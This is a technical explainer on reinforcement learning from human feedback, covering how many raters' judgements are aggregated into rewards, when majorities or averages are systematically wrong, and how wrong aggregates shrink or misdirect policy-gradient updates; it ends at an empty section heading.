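# Learning from aggregated human feedback when the aggregate may be wrong: how errors spread through online updates

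## How many people's feedback becomes one model update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise a good result, such as a clear summary, but nobody can write a formula for one. Researchers first used it on control problems and video games. It became widely known in late 2022 through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI trained with it.

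A developer usually collects judgements from many people, combines them, and adjusts the model to fit the combined result. If that result is wrong, the adjustment can make the model worse, and people then judge what the altered model produces. Whether the error dies out or grows depends on the details of each step.

### One update from start to finish

A language model's policy is the rule that gives each possible response a probability. Suppose users ask for the capital of Australia, and the policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4.

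1. The model responds. Out of ten sampled responses, six name Canberra and four name Sydney.
2. People judge. Five raters pick the answer they think is right: two pick Canberra, three pick Sydney.
3. A rule combines the judgements. A majority vote yields "Sydney". This single value is the *aggregate*, and the procedure that computes it is the *aggregation rule*.
4. The aggregate becomes a reward. Each response that names Sydney earns 1, and each response that names Canberra earns 0.
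5. The parameters change. These are the numbers inside the model (billions of them, in a large one) that determine its probabilities. The training algorithm shifts them so that rewarded responses become more likely.
6. The changed model answers the next users, and names Sydney more often than before.

Anyone with an atlas can see that step 3 went wrong. The atlas supplies a *reference answer*, an independently known correct answer for checking the aggregate. The training algorithm has neither a reference answer nor the individual votes, so under a majority vote, a 3–2 split and a unanimous 5–0 produce the same update.

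### What people contribute

The simplest form of feedback is a rating. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a scale from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). Many products use only a thumbs up or thumbs down.

Pairwise comparisons are more common in training. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing a good response. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. In early work at Anthropic, raters used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The developers then reduced each answer to "A beat B" before training, so the strength of each rater's preference was lost before the answers were combined. Lambert describes this reduction as the usual practice. Meta included a term for preference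 strength when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

People can also correct a response by rewriting it or explaining what is wrong with it. A correction carries more information than a score but is more complicated to collect. Corrections are also hard to aggregate, because two rewrites of a paragraph can't be averaged.

Finally there are implicit signals, where a developer infers a judgement from what users do. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it and types on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how such behaviour becomes a number. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$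 is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. The developer's choice of numbers has set the standard for a worthwhile suggestion, and no user ever answered a question about it. For Composer, Cursor's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, track whether an edit persists in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Signals like these are plentiful (Tab alone handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025) but ambiguous. A user who closes a tab may have found the answer or given up on it.

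### Rules for combining the judgements

A majority vote keeps the most common answer and discards the rest. An average keeps only the mean rating, which hides how much the raters disagree. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a mean of 3.4, and so do ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3.

Both rules treat all raters as equally trustworthy. A third approach weights each vote by an estimate of the rater's reliability. Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979. Their procedure alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each rater's error rate, using each estimate to improve the other, until both settle. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) applies this idea in a full training loop with many trainers. It builds on an older algorithm called Advise, in which a trainer marks an action as right or wrong. If the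 trainer's verdicts are correct with probability $C$, one "right" multiplies the odds in favour of that action by $C/(1-C)$. A trainer who is correct 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9. Two trainers who are correct 70% of the time multiply them by $7/3$ each, or about 5.4 together, so the first trainer outweighs the pair if they disagree. If a trainer is correct less than half the time, a "right" from that trainer lowers the odds.

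Advise requires the value of $C$ in advance and allows only one trainer. Erskine and colleagues estimate a separate $C$ for each trainer as feedback comes in, and combine the weighted verdicts with what the agent has learned from its environment. They tested the method with simulated trainers on three small games and a simulated blood-glucose control task, so we don't yet know how accurate the estimates would be with real people. Reliability weighting also works poorly when most raters make the same mistake, because a rater who agrees with the others on a wrong answer looks reliable.

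All these rules apply only to responses that somebody has judged, and training needs scores for a great many responses that nobody has. Developers therefore often fit a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements to predict how highly a response would be rated. The standard recipe uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

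$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a rater prefers $y_1$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$. If the two scores are equal, $y_1$ has a 50% chance of being preferred. If $y_1$ scores 1 higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected.

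If 100 people compare the same two responses and 70 prefer the first, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The 30 dissenting judgements only make the gap smaller than it would have been if everyone had agreed. In practice, most pairs get far fewer judgements, and the reward model pools them across similar prompts, so a mistake about one response can also raise the scores of responses that no rater saw.

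Developers can combine these rules. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds a separate reward model from each person's real-time scores, has these models vote on which of two behaviours is better, and trains a final reward model on the consensus. Other systems have no explicit voting step. In the Tab scheme, each suggestion a user accepts or rejects produces a separate reward, and the averaging over users happens in the parameter update.

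### The update itself

The most common way to turn rewards into new parameters is a policy gradient. In a basic form it is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{Bn} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ is the list of parameters, and $\eta$ (the learning rate) sets the size of the step.
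- $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, and $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of $n$ responses that the model gave to it.
- $\pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that response.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely.
- $r_{ij}$ is the reward for the response, and $\bar{r}_i$ is the average reward over all $n$ responses to the same prompt.

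A response that earned more than its group's average pulls the parameters towards itself, and a response that earned less pushes them away.

The Australian example can be computed by hand. Suppose the model has one parameter, $\theta$, and the probability of "Canberra" is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that 0.6 corresponds to $\theta \approx 0.41$. The mistaken vote gives an average reward of 0.4, so each Sydney response scores 0.6 above the average and each Canberra response 0.4 below it. With $\eta = 1$, the formula lowers $\theta$ by 0.24, and the probability of "Canberra" falls from 60% to about 54%. A correct vote would have raised it to about 66%. A mistaken vote can change the model only if the responses vary. If all ten had named Canberra, every reward would have been 0, equal to the average, so every term in the sum would have been zero and $\theta$ would have stayed the same.

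Real models share their parameters across all prompts, so the sum over $i$ mixes the effects of many right and wrong aggregates. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) applies updates of this form to mathematics problems and compares two rewards, one for matching the reference answer and one for matching the majority answer. The majority answer is the most frequent one among the model's own responses to the problem, so the votes don't come from people. The arithmetic after step 4 is the same for human votes, but the pattern of mistakes may well differ, and results about that pattern need separate evidence before anyone applies them to human raters.

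### Degrees of "online"

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, where the developer has only a dataset of preferences collected beforehand, from online RLHF, where the developer can keep collecting new ones. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the online setting as a loop in which, each round, the current policy generates new data and the developer updates both the reward estimate and the policy. An *online update* is a change to the model's parameters made from feedback on its recent behaviour. The changed model then produces the behaviour that people judge next.

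The delay between collecting feedback and updating the model varies widely. It is shortest in systems like TAMER, a method from around 2012 in which a person scores an agent's actions in real time as it learns. Cursor's updates are slower but still fast by industry standards. Jain reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and gather the data for the next step, and Jackson and colleagues report about five hours for Composer, including tests before release. Companies that buy preference data from outside vendors are slower still. Lambert describes weekly deliveries over a contract of perhaps six weeks, with raters judging responses from a recent model related to the one in training. The delay is longest with periodic retraining, in which a model such as ChatGPT goes through many rounds of training before and between releases. In September 2025 Jain wrote that most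 other providers gave users a new model only every few months.

A short cycle between collecting responses and updating the model has a mathematical advantage. The policy-gradient formula gives an unbiased estimate of the best direction only if the responses came from the policy being updated, and after one step the policy has changed. A short cycle also affects how errors spread, because it lets people object to a bad change earlier but lets that change shape the next round of feedback sooner.

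### Three ways for an aggregate to be wrong

An aggregate is most clearly wrong when it contradicts a fact, as the vote for Sydney does. Comparisons complicate this a little, because a rater who sees only "Sydney" and "a city in New Zealand" may sensibly prefer the first, even though it is false. More generally, Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is the better of the alternatives shown and need not be correct.

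An aggregate can also differ from what the same people would say with more time or information. For example, a programmer might keep an edit, then delete it days later when a bug surfaces. Composer users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished outcome. According to Lambert, preferences can also shift with fatigue as a person labels many examples in a row, and how the options are displayed influences the choice.

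An aggregate can also misrepresent people who disagree. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that circle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, but the real split is always two to one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states that the Bradley–Terry formula covers only preferences that a single score can express and that never run in circles. A better reward model of the same type would not help. Theorems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, show that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every reasonable fairness condition at once.

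Most measurements of how wrong aggregates affect a model cover aggregates that contradict a fact, because those errors are easier to count. Mathematics problems, for example, come with an answer key. Measuring the effect of hasty ratings requires going back to the same raters later with better information. Where people simply disagree, there may be no reference answer to count errors against.

### Notation

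Four quantities recur in the theory and the experiments.

- $m$ is the number of votes or ratings that go into one aggregate.
- $\varepsilon$ is the error fraction: the share of aggregates in a batch that are wrong. It describes the combined labels and not the individual raters, whose own error rate may be higher or lower. It has a definite value only where reference answers exist.
- $\tau$ is the strength of the pull towards a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Many developers maximise the average reward minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. (Lambert writes $\beta$ for this strength, a letter that Wilson and colleagues use for something else.) Take the pair of responses that split 100 people 70 to 30, and a reference model that gives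 both the same probability. At $\tau = 1$ the best policy under this objective gives the popular response 70% of the time, at $\tau = 0.5$ about 84%, and at $\tau = 0.1$ practically always. A weak pull turns a modest majority into near-unanimous behaviour.
- $s$ is the sensitivity of the feedback to the model: how far the collected feedback shifts for each unit of change in the parameters. For a fixed dataset $s$ is zero. It is above zero when a changed model shows people different responses to judge, or when people get used to the model's style and begin to rate by it.

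## Theory: when a majority or average of raters is wrong

The usual argument for asking many people goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of $m$ raters independently picks the right one with probability $p$. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if $p$ is above one half, a larger group is more likely to produce a correct majority, and the chance approaches 100% as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, a larger group does worse, and the best group is a single rater.

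For an odd number of raters, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ raters are right. With 11 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the terms from $k=6$ to $k=11$ add up to about 0.75, so the majority is right more often than any one of them. With 101 such raters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

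### Items that mislead everyone

The theorem requires independent errors, meaning that one rater's mistake gives no information about anyone else's. Real raters have often read the same websites and followed the same instructions, so many of them make some of the same mistakes, called shared errors.

Keep the average accuracy at 60%, but let one item in five be misleading, like a question about Australia's capital for people who know only its largest city. On the misleading items each rater is right 30% of the time, and on the rest 67.5%. The average is still $0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 67.5\% = 60\%$, so a developer who checked each rater's overall score against an answer key would notice no difference. The majority's chance of being right, however, changes a great deal:

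| Raters | All items alike | One item in five misleading | The misleading items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% | 8% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | under 0.01% |

Adding raters cannot raise the accuracy above 80%. Extra votes help on the ordinary items, but on the misleading ones they remove the small chance that the majority happens to be right.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule. Let $S$ be whatever the raters share on a particular item, and let $p(S)$ be each rater's chance of being right given $S$. As the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that $p(S)$ is below one half, which is 20% here. Correlated errors alone don't create this floor. If accuracy varied between 55% and 65% from item to item, raters would still tend to fail on the same items, but the majority's accuracy would still approach 100%, only more slowly.

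One way to measure the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent raters would produce equally variable votes. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is $c$, the answer is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

which never exceeds $1/c$. In the example $c$ is about 0.09, so a million raters are worth about 11. (This figure describes how much the vote share varies, and not how often the majority is right. Eleven independent raters would be right 75% of the time, and the million correlated ones 80%.)

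Recent measurements of this quantity come from panels of language models that judge other models' outputs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and the best single judge outperformed the panel. The formula also applies to human raters, but these numbers don't, because humans may share more or fewer errors than these judges.

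### Majority bias and sampling variation

A vote can go wrong because most people have the wrong answer, or because the few who voted weren't typical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their votes come from a model's own samples, which they then use for training, but the algebra is the same for people drawn at random from a large pool.

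Take an item with two possible answers, and let $\rho$ be the chance that a randomly chosen vote is right. Three quantities describe what happens when $m$ people vote, with $m$ odd so that there are no ties:

- $B$ is the *majority bias*. It equals 1 if the most common answer would still be wrong with unlimited votes ($\rho < 1/2$), and 0 if it would be right.
- $V$ is the *sampling variation*, the chance that $m$ votes pick a different answer from the one unlimited votes would pick.
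- $U$ is the chance that the aggregate is wrong.

If unlimited votes would pick the right answer, the aggregate is wrong only when the sample departs from it, which has probability $V$. If unlimited votes would pick the wrong answer, the aggregate is wrong unless the sample departs from it, which has probability $1-V$. Together,

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V) = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

Sampling variation is harmful on an item with $B=0$, but the sign in front of $V$ flips when $B=1$, because the vote can then be right only through chance variation in the sample.

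More votes reduce $V$ quickly. For the sample to pick a different answer from the full population, the share of right votes has to end up on the other side of one half from $\rho$, a distance of at least $|\rho - 1/2|$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that an average of $m$ independent votes strays that far in a given direction with probability at most

$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\gamma^2\right), \qquad \gamma = \left|\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

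The margin $\gamma$ has a large effect because it is squared in the bound. Guaranteeing $V$ below 1% with this bound takes about 58 votes if the population splits 70–30, 231 if it splits 60–40, and 922 if it splits 55–45. The bound is also conservative. For 11 votes and a 60–40 split, it guarantees only that $V$ is at most 80%, while the true value is about 25%.

Averaged over all items, $U$ is the expected value of the error fraction $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of items with $B=1$, and suppose every item has a margin of at least $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues show that

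$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[U] - \alpha\,\right| \le \exp\left(-2m\gamma^2\right)$$

In the example with misleading items, $\alpha$ is 20% and the smallest margin is 0.175. With 101 raters, the expected share of wrong aggregates is therefore within about 0.2 percentage points of 20%. A developer who pays for a thousand raters per item will still get almost exactly 20% wrong labels.

The exact formula holds only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, a sample that differs from a wrong majority may also be wrong, so sampling corrects fewer of the majority's errors by chance.

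Average ratings behave in a similar way. Suppose each rating is the response's true quality, plus a shared error $b$ that all raters make about that response, plus an individual error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $m$ ratings then has an expected squared error of $b^2 + \sigma^2/m$. If raters overrate a response by 0.4 points on a five-point scale and their individual errors have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 0.36 with five raters and 0.17 with 100. No number of raters can bring it below 0.16. A majority vote can be less sensitive, because a shared error changes the winner only if it puts more than half the votes on the wrong side, while any shared error shifts an average. But if the developer only wants to know which of two responses is better, shared errors reverse the order of the averages only when the difference between those errors is larger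 than the difference in quality.

### Why the votes can't reveal a wrong majority

Suppose 97 out of 100 raters say a statement is true. We would expect this result if the statement is true and each rater has a 97% chance of being right, but we would expect it equally if the statement is false and each rater has a 3% chance of being right. Every possible pattern of votes has the same probability under both explanations, so collecting more votes can't favour either. Wang and colleagues conclude that majority bias can't in general be identified without outside information. Their training method uses the winning answer's share of the vote to judge how stable the result is, and they note that this share doesn't establish whether the answer is correct.

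How reliably strong agreement indicates a correct answer depends on the mix of items. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, simulated two-answer questions with randomly chosen difficulty and found that a 90% majority was right about 90% of the time, while a 55% majority was barely better than chance.

The misleading items from earlier give the opposite pattern. With 101 raters, a typical misleading item gets a 70% majority for the wrong answer, and a typical ordinary item gets a 67.5% majority for the right one. By Bayes' rule, a 60–41 majority then has about an 8% chance of being wrong, and an 80–21 majority has about a 46% chance. A developer who kept only the items with the strongest agreement would have a worse set of labels. Developers need reference answers for at least some items to know which of the two patterns applies to their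 data.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Many people have since used their alternating procedure on crowdsourced labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips that annotators labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, used it in roughly this form:

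1. Make a first guess at the right answer for each item, usually the majority answer.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses, and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probable answer for each item, giving more weight to raters with low estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let $z_{ij}$ be rater $j$'s answer on item $i$, let $f_k$ be the estimated share of items whose true answer is $k$, and let $q_j(z \mid k)$ be the estimated chance that rater $j$ answers $z$ when the truth is $k$. Then

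$$P(\text{truth of item } i \text{ is } k \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; f_k \prod_{j} q_j(z_{ij} \mid k)$$

Step 2 uses these probabilities to re-estimate $q_j(z \mid k)$, the share of the items with probable truth $k$ on which rater $j$ answered $z$ (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). Each rater has a separate error rate for each true answer, so the method can handle a rater who rarely misses a disease but often diagnoses it in healthy patients.

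The product in the formula is valid only if raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the model. When it holds, the method can work very well. *Snorkel* (2017), a system for building training labels from many unreliable sources, gives a bound for the case in which each rater is equally accurate on both answers. With $m$ raters who each label any given item with probability $\ell$, the average error rate is at most $\exp(-2m\ell^2(\bar{a}-1/2)^2)$, where $\bar{a}$ is the raters' mean accuracy. This is almost the same expression as before, and it requires $\bar{a}$ to be above one half.

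Suppose five raters label 100 true-or-false statements, half of them true. Three are generalists who learned the subject from the same faulty textbook. They all give the same answers, right on 80 statements and wrong on 20. The other two are specialists who are always right.

In step 1, the majority answer is the generalists' answer on all 100 statements, since they outnumber the specialists three to two. In step 2, the generalists get an estimated error rate of 0% and the specialists get 20%, when the true rates are the reverse. Step 3 gives the generalists more weight, so no label changes and the procedure stops.

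The procedure could also stop at the correct solution if it started there. But the method is designed to find the explanation that makes the observed votes most probable, and the wrong solution makes them more than $10^{21}$ times as probable as the correct one does. Under the independence assumption, the correct solution requires three people to have made the same 20 mistakes by coincidence, while the wrong one requires only two.

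*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". It works better against careless raters, whose mistakes are scattered.

An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. It sets the chance that rater $j$ labels item $i$ correctly to $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is the easiness of the item. A misleading item would have a negative $\beta_i$, so able raters would label it correctly less than half the time. But reversing both the item's true label and the sign of $\beta_i$ leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires an assumption beyond the votes, such as that misleading items are rare.

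The simplest such reason comes from test items with known answers. If the developer in the example checked ten randomly chosen statements, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one came from the faulty part of the textbook, and one is enough to show that the generalists aren't perfect. Another option is to give extra weight to agreement between raters who usually disagree, as Community Notes does on X.

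### Asking raters to predict the vote

Prelec and colleagues propose asking each rater to answer a question and to predict how many others will give each answer. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

The study's main example is the statement "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania". Most participants wrongly said yes (the capital is Harrisburg), and they expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, since they could see why others would guess Philadelphia. The average predicted share of "yes" votes was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, which made "no" more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular".

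Asking people how confident they are would not have been enough. In the study, both camps were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that even perfectly rational raters can produce the same votes and the same confidence levels on two questions with opposite answers. They illustrate this with idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and a similar one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

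| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

Raters base their predictions on how they know people would vote in each case. In the Philadelphia model, 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would if it weren't. A "yes" voter thinks there is a two-thirds probability that it is the capital, and so predicts that about 86% of people will vote yes. A "no" voter puts the probability at one sixth and predicts about 71%. The average prediction across all voters is 81%.

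The general proof uses the same idea. Let $a$ be the share of people who actually vote for the right answer, and let $a'$ be the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. People's evidence has some connection to the truth, so $a$ is larger than $a'$. A rater who gives the right answer a probability of $c$ predicts that its share will be $c\,a + (1-c)\,a'$, which is below $a$ unless the rater is certain, so the average prediction for the right answer is too low.

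This proof makes demanding assumptions. It assumes two possible answers and an unlimited number of raters, at least some of whom vote for the wrong answer. Given the truth, each rater's evidence is independent of the others'. Raters start from the same background beliefs, know how common each kind of evidence would be under either answer, reason by Bayes' rule and report honestly. Some departures from these assumptions are harmless, such as when a rater who finds the prediction too hard says 50%, which moves the result towards the ordinary majority. Dishonest predictions are more serious, because a rater can help a favourite answer by predicting a low vote for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions to discourage this.

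In tests with real people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predicted votes were close to an even split and so could seldom overturn a majority.

In the art-price data, majority voting also made a shared error worse. Most artworks are cheap, so art professionals tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, while the majority of the panel had a 10% chance. Prelec and colleagues explain that each person had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. Their method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to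 about 25%.

The method has two practical limits as a remedy for wrong aggregates in training. First, it needs a prediction from every rater, and most feedback doesn't include one. For example, a programmer who accepts or ignores a suggested edit hasn't predicted what other programmers would do. Second, it needs some rater to have the right evidence. If no rater can see a bug in a piece of code, there is no informed minority whose votes could be surprising.

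### Groups that want different things

So far each item has had one right answer. A reward model also has to combine people who simply want different things, and it usually does so without any record of who they are. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*: anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the data that the reward model receives. They prove that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats another option. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, equal attention to every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option its own score.)

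This can produce a strange ranking. Suppose that an assistant can answer a tax question with a full calculation (A), a short summary (B) or a link to the official guidance (C). The numbers below come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, and show how much each group of users values each option:

| Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
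| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Option A has by far the highest average value, and it beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But B beats C with 90%, which raises B's Borda count. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 65% (40% against A and 90% against C), and C wins 25%, so the reward model ranks B first.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that B would beat A 54% of the time, although 60% of users prefer A. If the developer then trains a policy with $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference model that treats the three options equally, the best policy gives B about 81% of the time. This happens even though nobody made a mistake and the preferences contain no cycle. If the developer had never collected comparisons with C, the same users' answers would have put A first.

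The majority can also be wrong because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that can mention Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 units. But responses that include the information lose 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

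No algorithm can always identify the option with the higher average value from comparisons alone. Suppose half of users value an option at 3 and the other half at −1, compared with 0 for the alternative. The option's average value is +1. If the values were instead 1 and −3, the average would be −1. Users split 50–50 on every comparison in both cases, so the data are identical even though the better option is different. This resembles the problem with a confident wrong majority, except that an answer key wouldn't help. The developer would have to find out how much each option matters to people.

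The average value may not be the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and that the Borda count gives such preferences less weight. They also show that ranking by average value and ranking by Borda count agree if hidden context affects every option in the same random way. The rankings can disagree when it affects some options much more than others, as with the grants.

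A partial remedy is to detect the disagreement. In *distributional preference learning*, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and the range is wide where people's judgements conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons from Anthropic, some labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half by the opposite standard, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method, which ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate from the predicted range, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

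These figures describe how the reward models ranked responses, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave. The method also depends on raters disagreeing. If they all make the same mistake, it can predict a narrow range that is in the wrong place.

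## Theory: what a wrong aggregate does to the parameters

Each update mixes right and wrong aggregates, so the damage depends on how the errors add up within one update and over many updates. Suppose for now that the raters make the same kinds of mistakes however the model changes.

### Splitting an update into two parts

Let $G^*$ be the update that a batch of prompts would produce if every aggregate matched its reference answer, and let $G$ be the update that the actual aggregates produce. Each is a list of numbers, one per parameter, and we can picture it as an arrow. Wilson and colleagues write the actual arrow as the sum of two arrows at right angles:

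$$G = (1-\beta)\,G^* + E_\perp$$

The *shrinkage* $\beta$ is the fraction of the correct step missing from the actual update. The *misdirection* $E_\perp$ is the part of the update perpendicular to the correct step. Let $R$ be the length of the misdirection divided by the length of $G^*$. The angle between the actual update and the correct one then has a tangent of $R/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $R = 0.4$, the model takes 80% of the correct step, and its update points about 27 degrees away from the correct direction.

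Shrinkage on its own works like a lower learning rate, so the model learns the right things more slowly. Adam and similar optimisers largely cancel a steady shrinkage because they divide each step by the size of recent gradients. The danger is a $\beta$ above 1, which moves the model away from the right answers.

Misdirection is harder to notice because a small step at right angles to $G^*$ leaves the average correct reward on that batch almost unchanged. A developer who checked those prompts against an answer key would see little damage. The step's effects show up on other prompts, or in behaviour the answer key doesn't cover, such as the length or tone of responses.

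### Random mistakes shorten the step

On a question with two possible answers, a wrong aggregate swaps the rewards. Each response that should have earned 1 earns 0, and the reverse. Every response's distance from the group average changes sign, so a prompt that should have contributed $g$ to the update contributes $-g$. If each aggregate is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the prompt, the expected contribution is

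$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(-g) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g$$

Summed over all prompts, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G^*$. Random errors therefore shrink the update by a fraction $2\varepsilon$ but don't change its direction on average. In the Canberra example, a correct vote raises $\theta$ by 0.24. If 20% of such votes are wrong at random, the average rise is 0.144. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the average update is zero, so the model learns nothing on average.

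Wilson and colleagues prove the same result for mistakes that affect each response's reward separately. A reward $r$ that flips with probability $\varepsilon$ has expected value $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$, and subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$.

The expected update keeps its direction, but each batch becomes noisier relative to its signal. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many prompts, or 2.8 times as many when 20% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

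This result assumes that the error probability is the same for every prompt. If prompt $i$ has its own error probability $\varepsilon_i$, the expected update is $\sum_i (1-2\varepsilon_i)\,g_i$, and any prompt that misleads most raters pushes the parameters backwards. Suppose again that one item in five misleads most raters, and that there are so many raters that sampling variation hardly matters. Four fifths of the prompts then push forwards at full strength, and the other fifth push backwards just as strongly. If the misleading items teach the same general lessons as the rest, the result is 60% of the correct step, just as with random mistakes. But if the misleading items share a feature that the others lack, the model learns the opposite of what it should about that feature.

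### Errors with a common direction

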